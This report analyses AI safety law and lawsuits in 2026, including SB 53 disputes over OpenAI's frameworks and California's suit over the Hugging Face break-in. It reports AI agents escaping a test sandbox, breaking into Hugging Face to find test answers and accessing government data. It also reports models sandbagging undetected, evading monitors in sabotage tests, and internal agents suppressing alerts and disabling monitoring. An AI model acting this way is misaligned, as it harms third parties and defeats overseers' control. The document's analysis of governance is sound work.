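Under SB 53, employees can sue over retaliation. Only the attorney general can seek a penalty for any other violation, up to $1 million depending on its severity. The law doesn't give the attorney general the power to stop a model's release.

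### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made its first allegation against OpenAI in February 2026, three months before the company published its separate legal framework. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards.

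OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the framework requires these safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI also acknowledged having no robust way to test for it. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project and so isn't neutral, but she adds that the blogger thezvi and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording was clear.

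OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report it released with the model, so outsiders learned of the narrower rule only when OpenAI was already applying it. The law would have required OpenAI to publish a justification if it had narrowed the rule by amending its framework, but by calling the change a clarification, it could avoid that requirement. A court could decide whether the clarification was really an amendment, but only if the attorney general brought a case. No official finding on the allegation has become public.

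The group also argues that SpaceXAI, the renamed xAI, may have broken the law by not publishing transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*. This allegation needs less interpretation than the OpenAI dispute, which depends on what a sentence in a framework means. Anyone can check whether a company has posted a report by the day of a release.

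### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework and named it as its framework under SB 53. The document lists four categories of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It also describes risk tiers numbered one to three for rating a model.

On 14 September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times by releasing models without publishing the ratings. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, lists the releases as the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. She found that the system cards never mention the tiers. The cards instead give ratings under the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI rated all three versions of GPT-5.6 High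 for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and below High for AI self-improvement.

OpenAI promises less in its Frontier Governance Framework than the allegation suggests. It defines tiers for only three of the four categories. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and says monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. It uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which gives it some room not to assign one. It promises to publish "details" of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", but doesn't expressly promise to publish the tier.

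Readers can largely work out the missing tiers for cyber and biological risks, so publishing the tier numbers would have told them little more about these dangers. The definition of Tier 3 for cyber offence closely matches the Critical threshold that GPT-6 Astra met, and Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons uses the same test as the High threshold.

The gap matters more for loss of control, which has no category of its own in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI did publish a lot of relevant evidence about GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's tests, the model stayed within its restrictions more often than its predecessor, but its written reasoning was less likely to reveal misbehaviour. When OpenAI told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

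A model belongs in Tier 2 for loss of control if it can do complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of tests. OpenAI had to decide whether evading monitors in some tests counted as reliable. Readers of the system card can't tell whether it made that decision or what it concluded.

OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices align with specific regulations. This doesn't answer the allegation, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the framework it adopted under that law, and OpenAI chose the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose.

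OpenAI could argue more convincingly that its alignment tests were its assessment of loss of control, that the system card summarises their results, and that assigning a tier wasn't yet practicable because most of the tiers in that category are still exploratory. A court might accept this. But OpenAI also wrote that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If it did so for GPT-6 Astra, the tier was one of the results that SB 53 requires it to summarise publicly. If it didn't, it will have trouble showing that it followed its own procedure. The allegation is therefore plausible for loss of control, weak for harmful manipulation and mostly a matter of form for the other two categories.

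Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said on 30 September that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He mentioned the Hugging Face break-in as one subject of interest. He has not announced a decision on whether the missing tiers broke the law.

### How much a fine would hurt

The maximum for three violations is $3 million. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so the attorney general could argue that each missing tier is a separate violation. Three releases with three defined sets of tiers would then be nine violations, with a maximum of $9 million. A court could impose much less, since the penalty depends on severity and OpenAI published most of the underlying evidence.

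Even the higher fine, $3 million, is small for a company of OpenAI's size. It is 0.6% of $500 million, the minimum annual revenue at which a developer can be fined. Anthropic's annual revenue was nearing $20 billion in early 2026, according to Gallagher, and a company earning that much takes in $3 million about every 80 minutes. She gives OpenAI's valuation as $730 billion, more than 240,000 times the fine.

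Compliance can cost far more than the $1 million fine, given how much computing power OpenAI's new monitoring uses. A developer that cared only about the fine would break its framework whenever a safeguard or delay cost more than that, which at this scale would be most of the time.

The fine is therefore unlikely to be the main deterrent. A finding that a developer broke a safety law would probably hurt more, because customers and investors could trust the company's assurances less. A developer that falsely claims to follow its framework also commits a separate violation, under the ban on misleading statements. Company lawyers now have a reason to check the framework before a release, which they may not have had when it was only a public pledge. The attorney general has stronger remedies under older laws, and California's November lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in seeks court-ordered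 changes and the surrender of profits, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

These deterrents work only if someone notices a violation and the attorney general pursues it. In the two disputes over OpenAI's models, a small nonprofit had to compare the company's documents with each other, and it couldn't demand the internal risk assessments that might have settled either dispute. OpenAI wrote only one of those documents, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. It was already publishing its Preparedness Framework and system cards before the law.

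### Does the law reward vague promises?

SB 53 punishes developers for breaking their own rules but doesn't set a minimum for what those rules contain. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told *Fortune* that it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". Because a promise that says very little is hard to break, a cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise less.

xAI's framework of August 2025, from before the law took effect, shows why such advice would be tempting. Gallagher writes that xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a public honesty test called MASK. One week later it released a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. The number made the apparent breach obvious to anyone who looked. Under SB 53, the same promise would also expose the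 company to a fine, which it could avoid by replacing the number with a phrase such as "acceptable levels of honesty".

Gallagher reports that shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy as its legal framework. The compliance document defines risk tiers but, in her account, attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, which California can't enforce as a framework. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause from that policy.

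OpenAI also has two documents, and the legal one contains many qualifications. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk. But it lets OpenAI decide what is acceptable, and it lacks the Preparedness Framework's rule on halting development of a Critical model.

In Google's case, the discretion is over whether an update needs new evaluations. Its framework calls for them when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. A week after the update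 it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Under SB 53, each developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the law may not settle such a case.

None of this proves that the law weakened the promises. Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping the pause, and might have dropped it even without SB 53. The law also requires a framework to cover all ten subjects, so a developer can't leave out internal use or the security of its weights. The policy writer Dean Ball, whose view Gallagher reports, says the lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to choose the best standards. He is probably right about technical tests, since a number written into law in 2025 might already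 measure the wrong thing.

But a law could require developers to name their tests in their frameworks, state which result triggers which safeguard, and publish the rating for every release, without choosing the numbers for them. That would have prevented most of the argument over the tiers. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after scoring the law against ten principles for governing AI. It called SB 53 "foundational but limited" and found that it met the principles only partly or vaguely.

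California's government now wants more than disclosure. On 18 September, Newsom, who had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Under them, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing from training onwards, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The recommendations are not yet law.

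Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised on that report, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a way to set such standards without legislators writing the technical details. The government would decide what results it wants, and private bodies licensed by the government would compete to develop methods for achieving them. AI developers would no longer write their own rules, but the government would have to stop the private bodies from competing to be the most lenient.

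OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen it in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in became public. It wants the law to require developers to monitor for serious incidents while training and testing models, and to strengthen their cybersecurity. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them. The $500 million revenue limit addresses most of that concern for now. Kimura's objection would be stronger if California applied the requirements to every developer, as the wording of its November recommendations suggests.

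### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act is similar. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California. Gallagher notes that New York also requires developers to follow what they publish, so it too may encourage vagueness. Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits.

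OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This would spare developers from following several slightly different laws, but it would keep the same weakness unless Congress also set minimum standards.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they do so. The act as adopted in 2024 let the European Commission fine them from August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

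The code also calls for more specific frameworks than SB 53 does. A framework text hosted by METR and dated November 2025 uses the same four risk categories as OpenAI's. It defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards required at each and estimates when the developer may reach the higher ones. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the code and SB 53, which may explain why it includes tiers that SB 53 does not require.

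European duties also continue after release. OpenAI promises to decide at least every six months whether to update its risk report on its most capable models, and to revise the report if something materially undermines its reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable. If it finds that it hasn't followed the code, it promises to make and carry out a plan to fix the problem.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act both regulate developers, so neither does much about partners. SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trained the model, so a cloud host or a toymaker has none unless it also trains frontier models. If the law had applied to GPT-4 in 2022, OpenAI would have had to follow its framework when it supplied the model, but Microsoft would not have been penalized for running it in India without approval. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and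 the federal government, so the Pentagon could negotiate terms that override it.

The EU's act does cover some partners. A developer must give companies that build on its model the technical information they need to meet their own obligations. Those obligations depend on what the company's product does and are strictest for uses such as hiring or medical devices. A partner that retrains a model heavily enough can take on a developer's duties for the changed version. But the act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not help a developer whose partner put a model on a closed military network.

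## Lawsuits against OpenAI by California and Elon Musk

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws much older than SB 53. The state accuses the company of misleading the public and of endangering it by testing powerful models without adequate controls. Six months earlier, Elon Musk had lost a suit over OpenAI's founding promises because he sued too late. A court can order a company to change its practices and give up profits, and it can make executives testify. But someone with the right to sue must do so in time and then prove the case with evidence that is mostly inside the company.

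### The break-in at Hugging Face

California's case grew out of an accident during safety testing. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had left off some of the protections on its public models to see the test models' full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, and looked there for the answers to their test. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part, along with a more capable research model that it never meant to release. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state's complaint describes about 700 agents (copies of a model working on their own) attacking for about two and a half days.

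Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in, then announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected it with its own tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert prompted the company to investigate on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and it announced its involvement the next day. OpenAI therefore disclosed its involvement quickly but took at least nine days to discover it, since its models had been inside Hugging Face's servers by 11 July.

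According to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has stressed that the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. OpenAI's own dates support him. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity "internally". That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but it could suggest to readers that OpenAI had caught the attack.

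The earlier warning signs matter more in court. In late May, more than seven weeks before the alert, a team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff closed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating with each other, or what it meant.

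### From investigation to lawsuit

Fifteen other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter in which attorneys general argued that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. A demand to preserve records is a modest step, but it makes it much riskier for a company to destroy evidence later.

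Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued both the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls in San Francisco Superior Court 47 days later.

The two sides disagree about what OpenAI handed over in between. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes the complaint, via the news site CyberScoop, as saying the state received "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times. Both accounts may be accurate, because briefings don't replace documents. In a briefing, the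 company chooses what to present, and investigators have nothing to check it against.

Bonta's repeated figure of 80 incidents also needs care. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these cases are self-reported and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI says it has found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face incident. In response, the state cites an episode from June, in which OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, including a health statistics portal. A trial could establish how severe the other cases were, which outsiders can't judge now.

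### What California has to prove

The main claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. An attorney general can sue under it without having lost anything, but private claimants must have lost money or property, which rules out most people who were merely alarmed by the incident.

The state's claim that OpenAI misled the public falls under the word "fraudulent". CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The state has to show that these statements were likely to deceive members of the public. Unlike a customer suing for ordinary fraud, it doesn't have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive or that a particular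 customer relied on the statements.

The claim would still be hard to prove. OpenAI can argue that "strict" is a matter of opinion and that it did have controls, which its models defeated by exploiting flaws nobody knew about. It can also argue that people paying for ChatGPT have no reason to care how it isolates a model it never intends to sell. The state's best answer is probably that OpenAI presents itself to customers as a careful company, and that they believe they are paying partly for careful testing. The claim will be stronger if the state can find specific statements that employees knew were false when OpenAI published them.

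The testing itself fits the term "unfair". Californian courts have defined the word in several ways, and one common approach weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. OpenAI has called the attack unprecedented. Both can be true, since a careful company can foresee an accident that would be the first of its kind. The signs in May and the outage in July support the state's argument that the attack was foreseeable. The people who saw the signs were not the people who ran the response, but that doesn't help OpenAI much, because courts generally hold a company responsible for what its staff know in the course of their work.

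The state also objects that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Computer-crime laws usually cover such access only when someone gains it knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as "dangerous actions that no human directed", so a prosecutor would have trouble proving that anyone had that knowledge or intent. That may be why California has brought a civil case, which depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen and prevented.

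The other claim is public nuisance. Under California law, this is a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety, that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this threat outweighs the testing's social value. This is the more ambitious claim, because most of the harm has not happened yet. The known victims are Hugging Face, a handful of other services and some government websites. Bonta talks about power grids and hospitals, which OpenAI's agents are not known to have harmed. To find a public nuisance, a court would have to decide either that a serious risk to many people is itself an interference or that the intrusions so far are enough.

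OpenAI can also defend the tests. A developer that never measures a model's ability to attack can't know which safeguards it needs before release, and OpenAI's own safety framework requires such measurements. The state objects to how OpenAI ran the tests, and it will need to describe a safer test and show that it was practical in July 2026. Within weeks, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments and much more monitoring, which gives the state part of that evidence.

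### Remedies and the absence of SB 53

California wants an order that would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. OpenAI says it is already doing both. However, it can relax voluntary measures whenever it likes, whereas a judge can punish a company that disobeys an order. OpenAI may argue that the order is unnecessary because the company has already changed. If the order uses vague wording, such as "adequate" monitoring, it would start the same arguments over meaning that Wang and colleagues found in the White House pledges.

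The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. Nobody knows how many violations a court would count, and the total would depend mostly on its method of counting. If it counted 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, or $400,000 for the two named so far. If it counted a misleading statement once for every Californian customer likely to have seen it, and there were a million such customers, the penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant.

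SB 53 has a much higher maximum penalty, $1 million per violation, but neither of the two claims that IBTimes UK lists is under that law. One likely reason is a gap in what the law requires companies to report. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported soon after the break-in that OpenAI wasn't required to report the incident under SB 53. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the researcher Mackenzie Arnold makes the same point about the laws of New York and Illinois, saying that the bar for reporting is so high that "almost nothing qualifies".

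The state also has less to prove under the older law. To win under SB 53, Bonta would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific commitment in its framework, or that it made a false statement about catastrophic risk without a reasonable, good-faith basis. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law doesn't depend on what OpenAI promised. That law also applies to any business, so the state could use it against a cloud host, a toymaker or a testing firm, which SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. But it gives companies little guidance beforehand. A developer knows from SB 53 that it must publish a report by the day of release, but it can only guess what a San Francisco judge will consider unfair.

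### OpenAI's reply and Anthropic's test runs

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that every major AI developer had run into the same problem and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published, the organisations it has notified, and its stronger safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the allegations.

The complaint about being singled out has some basis. The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar breaches, but California has sued only OpenAI. Bonta's office has also been examining Anthropic. The argument could also hurt OpenAI, because the break-in was easier to foresee if every major developer had already recognised the problem by July. OpenAI has a better case that nobody could have expected it to be ready if they recognised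 the problem only afterwards.

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 of its test runs and found three intrusions, or one for every 47,000 runs. All three occurred in tests that involved Irregular, a security firm that evaluates its models. OpenAI's figure of 80 measures something different. It counts losses of control, including some that may never have affected another organisation, and there is no published total of runs from which to calculate a rate. Even a low rate is only limited reassurance when a developer runs hundreds of thousands of tests and one bad run can give other agents a way out, as happened at OpenAI.

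OpenAI ran its tests in-house, but Irregular's involvement raises the question of who is responsible when a developer uses an outside tester. The developer trains the model and decides which protections to leave off, while the tester may build the test environment and be the only one monitoring what leaves it. After an intrusion, each can plausibly blame the other, and each may assume the other has told the victim. A contract can prevent most of this by specifying who must stop a runaway test, who must notify the system's owner, and within how many hours. Outsiders would need the same details, which a count of intrusions doesn't include, to judge whether a developer had behaved responsibly.

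Hugging Face suffered the clearest loss and has the simplest claim, but it is not known to have sued. It has worked with OpenAI on the investigation and joined a programme that gives it access to OpenAI's models for defending its own systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he was grateful for the collaboration. Cooperating may well be sensible for a company in its position, but it gives Hugging Face good commercial reasons to leave the matter to the authorities.

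### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida has asked a court for much more than California has. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face break-in. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, Uthmeier claims that OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT was deceptive, breached a duty of care and amounted to a public nuisance. The suit followed a shooting at Florida State University in 2025, after which prosecutors reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime.

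On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the order would bar OpenAI from developing any new model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. It would also bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting how safe, accurate or human ChatGPT is.

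Uthmeier based his case largely on OpenAI's own statements, including Altman's call for the industry to slow down and the company's disclosures of a series of incidents. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes his office calling the motion "a rare request for an injunction" because OpenAI had publicly backed the idea. But Altman had asked for rules that bind every developer, and an order against OpenAI alone would make it pause while its rivals continued. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and was willing to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

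A judge would normally grant such an order only if Florida was likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money couldn't repair, and had the public interest on its side. The restrictions on minors follow from a suit about how OpenAI sells ChatGPT, but the ban on new models doesn't, because nobody in Florida has bought them yet. The request as reported also doesn't specify who the third party would be or what standard it would apply, so a circuit court in Highlands County would have to create a licensing system for a company across the country. FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* reported that the decision was up to the judge, and no ruling is known to have followed.

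Days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a similar suit against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, asking for a pause in AI development, according to a MediaPost report relayed by the Russian site Sostav. Suing four competitors at once answers the objection about rivals. But private groups usually have to show that the defendant injured them in particular, which is difficult when everyone shares the danger.

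By using OpenAI's disclosures against it, both states could discourage other developers from disclosing problems. According to Associated Press, California cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. As far as is known, OpenAI published both voluntarily. Lawyers at other developers will see that this candour provided evidence against OpenAI, and may advise their clients to write less. A legal duty to report such incidents would reduce the problem, because companies could then face legal consequences for staying silent.

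### Musk's claim and the time limit

Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and others in 2015 and later left. He sued in 2024, accusing the company of abandoning its founding mission of developing AI for the benefit of humanity in favour of profit. One of his claims was breach of charitable trust. Under that doctrine, a charity that accepts money for a stated purpose must use it for that purpose. The case was therefore an unusual test of whether a court would enforce a developer's broadest promise, from which its more specific safety commitments are supposed to follow.

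It was unclear from the start whether Musk was the right person to sue OpenAI, because state attorneys general normally police charities on the public's behalf and donors have a more limited role. Musk named California Attorney General Bonta in the suit, and Bonta asked the court to dismiss him from it, as MLex reported in *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). Musk also wanted the state to join on his side, but Bonta's office declined in April 2025. It wrote that it could not see how the case served the public interest and that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to TechRider.ro's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, which relays a Reuters report.

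The state had reason to suspect Musk's motives, since he owned a competing AI company and had led a group that offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI that February. His lawyer answered that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. OpenAI (2025) called the offer a "fake takeover bid" in its counterclaims and asked the court to stop his attacks. Former employees and charity leaders, who had no such stake, also wanted to halt OpenAI's restructuring, so the concern was reasonable whatever Musk's motives were. Bonta pursued the concern by negotiating directly with OpenAI. The conditions he and Delaware's attorney general obtained that October included the safety committee's power to halt releases.

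The case went to trial in spring 2026, and Musk lost in May because he had sued too late. California's time limits for most civil claims of this sort are two to four years, generally starting when the claimant discovers the wrong or reasonably should have. OpenAI had openly added a for-profit company in 2019, five years before Musk sued. He could point to later events as the real betrayal, such as Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, but he still lost on timing. The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had made him an enforceable promise or broken one.

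Time limits on lawsuits exist because memories fade, documents disappear, and a company shouldn't have to plan around a claim that someone has held back for a decade. But they suit a missed payment better than a promise that erodes over years. Someone who sues at the first sign of change will be told that nothing has gone wrong yet, and by the time the harm is clear, the change that caused it may be too old to sue over.

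Several of these obstacles apply to OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team. Leike called the pledge an effective retention tool, so some researchers may be able to argue that they relied on it when they stayed. They would still have to show that it was a binding promise to them and that they lost money by relying on it, which is hard for people on generous salaries. They would also need OpenAI's records to prove how much computing power the team received. They probably knew of the shortfall by early 2024, so the shorter time limits have already passed. The public, for whose safety OpenAI made the pledge, has no contract with the company. An attorney general could avoid most of these difficulties by arguing that the pledge misled customers, but only within the Unfair Competition Law's four-year limit. For a statement made in July 2023, that limit would expire in July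 2027 unless a court let the period start later.

California has no such trouble over Hugging Face. It sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

### Testimony, and subpoenas against critics

Musk lost, but the sworn testimony from his case remains on record. Kolter testified that OpenAI's safety committee had formally asked for two delays, which he had declined to discuss with a reporter the year before. Murati described what Altman had told her about safety review for GPT-4 Turbo, and Rosie Campbell discussed the test in India. This testimony wasn't what Musk needed to win. It came out because lawyers in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses who would otherwise cite confidentiality or say nothing.

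Daniel Ho, who teaches technology law at Stanford, expects something similar from California's suit. He told Myrow that a judge might order better monitoring, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". That might be more useful to outsiders than the penalties, because it could show who at OpenAI received each warning and when, and what the 80 or so other incidents were. But the parties can settle before trial, as Myrow warns, and then most of the evidence may stay private. Even a trial wouldn't answer every question outsiders have, because the lawyers pursue what helps their own side.

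OpenAI has used the same powers against its critics, serving subpoenas in 2025 on small groups that had opposed its restructuring. It said it needed the subpoenas for the Musk case. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff delivered his at home. OpenAI asked for his communications with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees about SB 53, which Encode had helped to draft. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received a nearly identical demand, which also covered his group's contacts with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

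Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were behind such groups. Given Musk's interest in damaging OpenAI, asking about his money was reasonable. Asking for correspondence about a state law is harder to justify, because who funded Encode doesn't depend on what it told a legislator. Both men said Musk had not funded them. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

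A subpoena is routine legal work for a company of OpenAI's size, but it can take up weeks for a group with a few employees and require a lawyer. Former OpenAI employees may also hesitate to write to an organisation whose messages the company has tried to obtain. Encode and the Midas Project have since done much of the public work comparing OpenAI's conduct with its promises.

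## What outside evaluators and auditors can check

California's lawyers can demand OpenAI's internal records because something has already gone wrong. Outside evaluators sometimes see such records before that point, but only if the developer gives them access and its employees can talk to them openly. OpenAI raised doubts about whether its employees can do so when it dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, including its main technical contact for an evaluator.

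### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the start of October. Korbak had dealt with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, while it investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. Balesni had also worked on the incident. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he was working across companies to keep models monitorable, meaning that people can still catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up.

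OpenAI's first statement accused the three researchers, without naming them, of breaking its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. It denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns.

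The researchers called these reasons a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

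Both sides agree that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the handling of information. They disagree about whether anyone broke a rule and whether the stated reason was the real one. The messages to METR, the policy in force at the time and the access log for the executive's inbox could settle much of the dispute. METR has its side of the correspondence but declined to comment on the dismissals. No court, regulator or outside investigator is known to have reached a finding.

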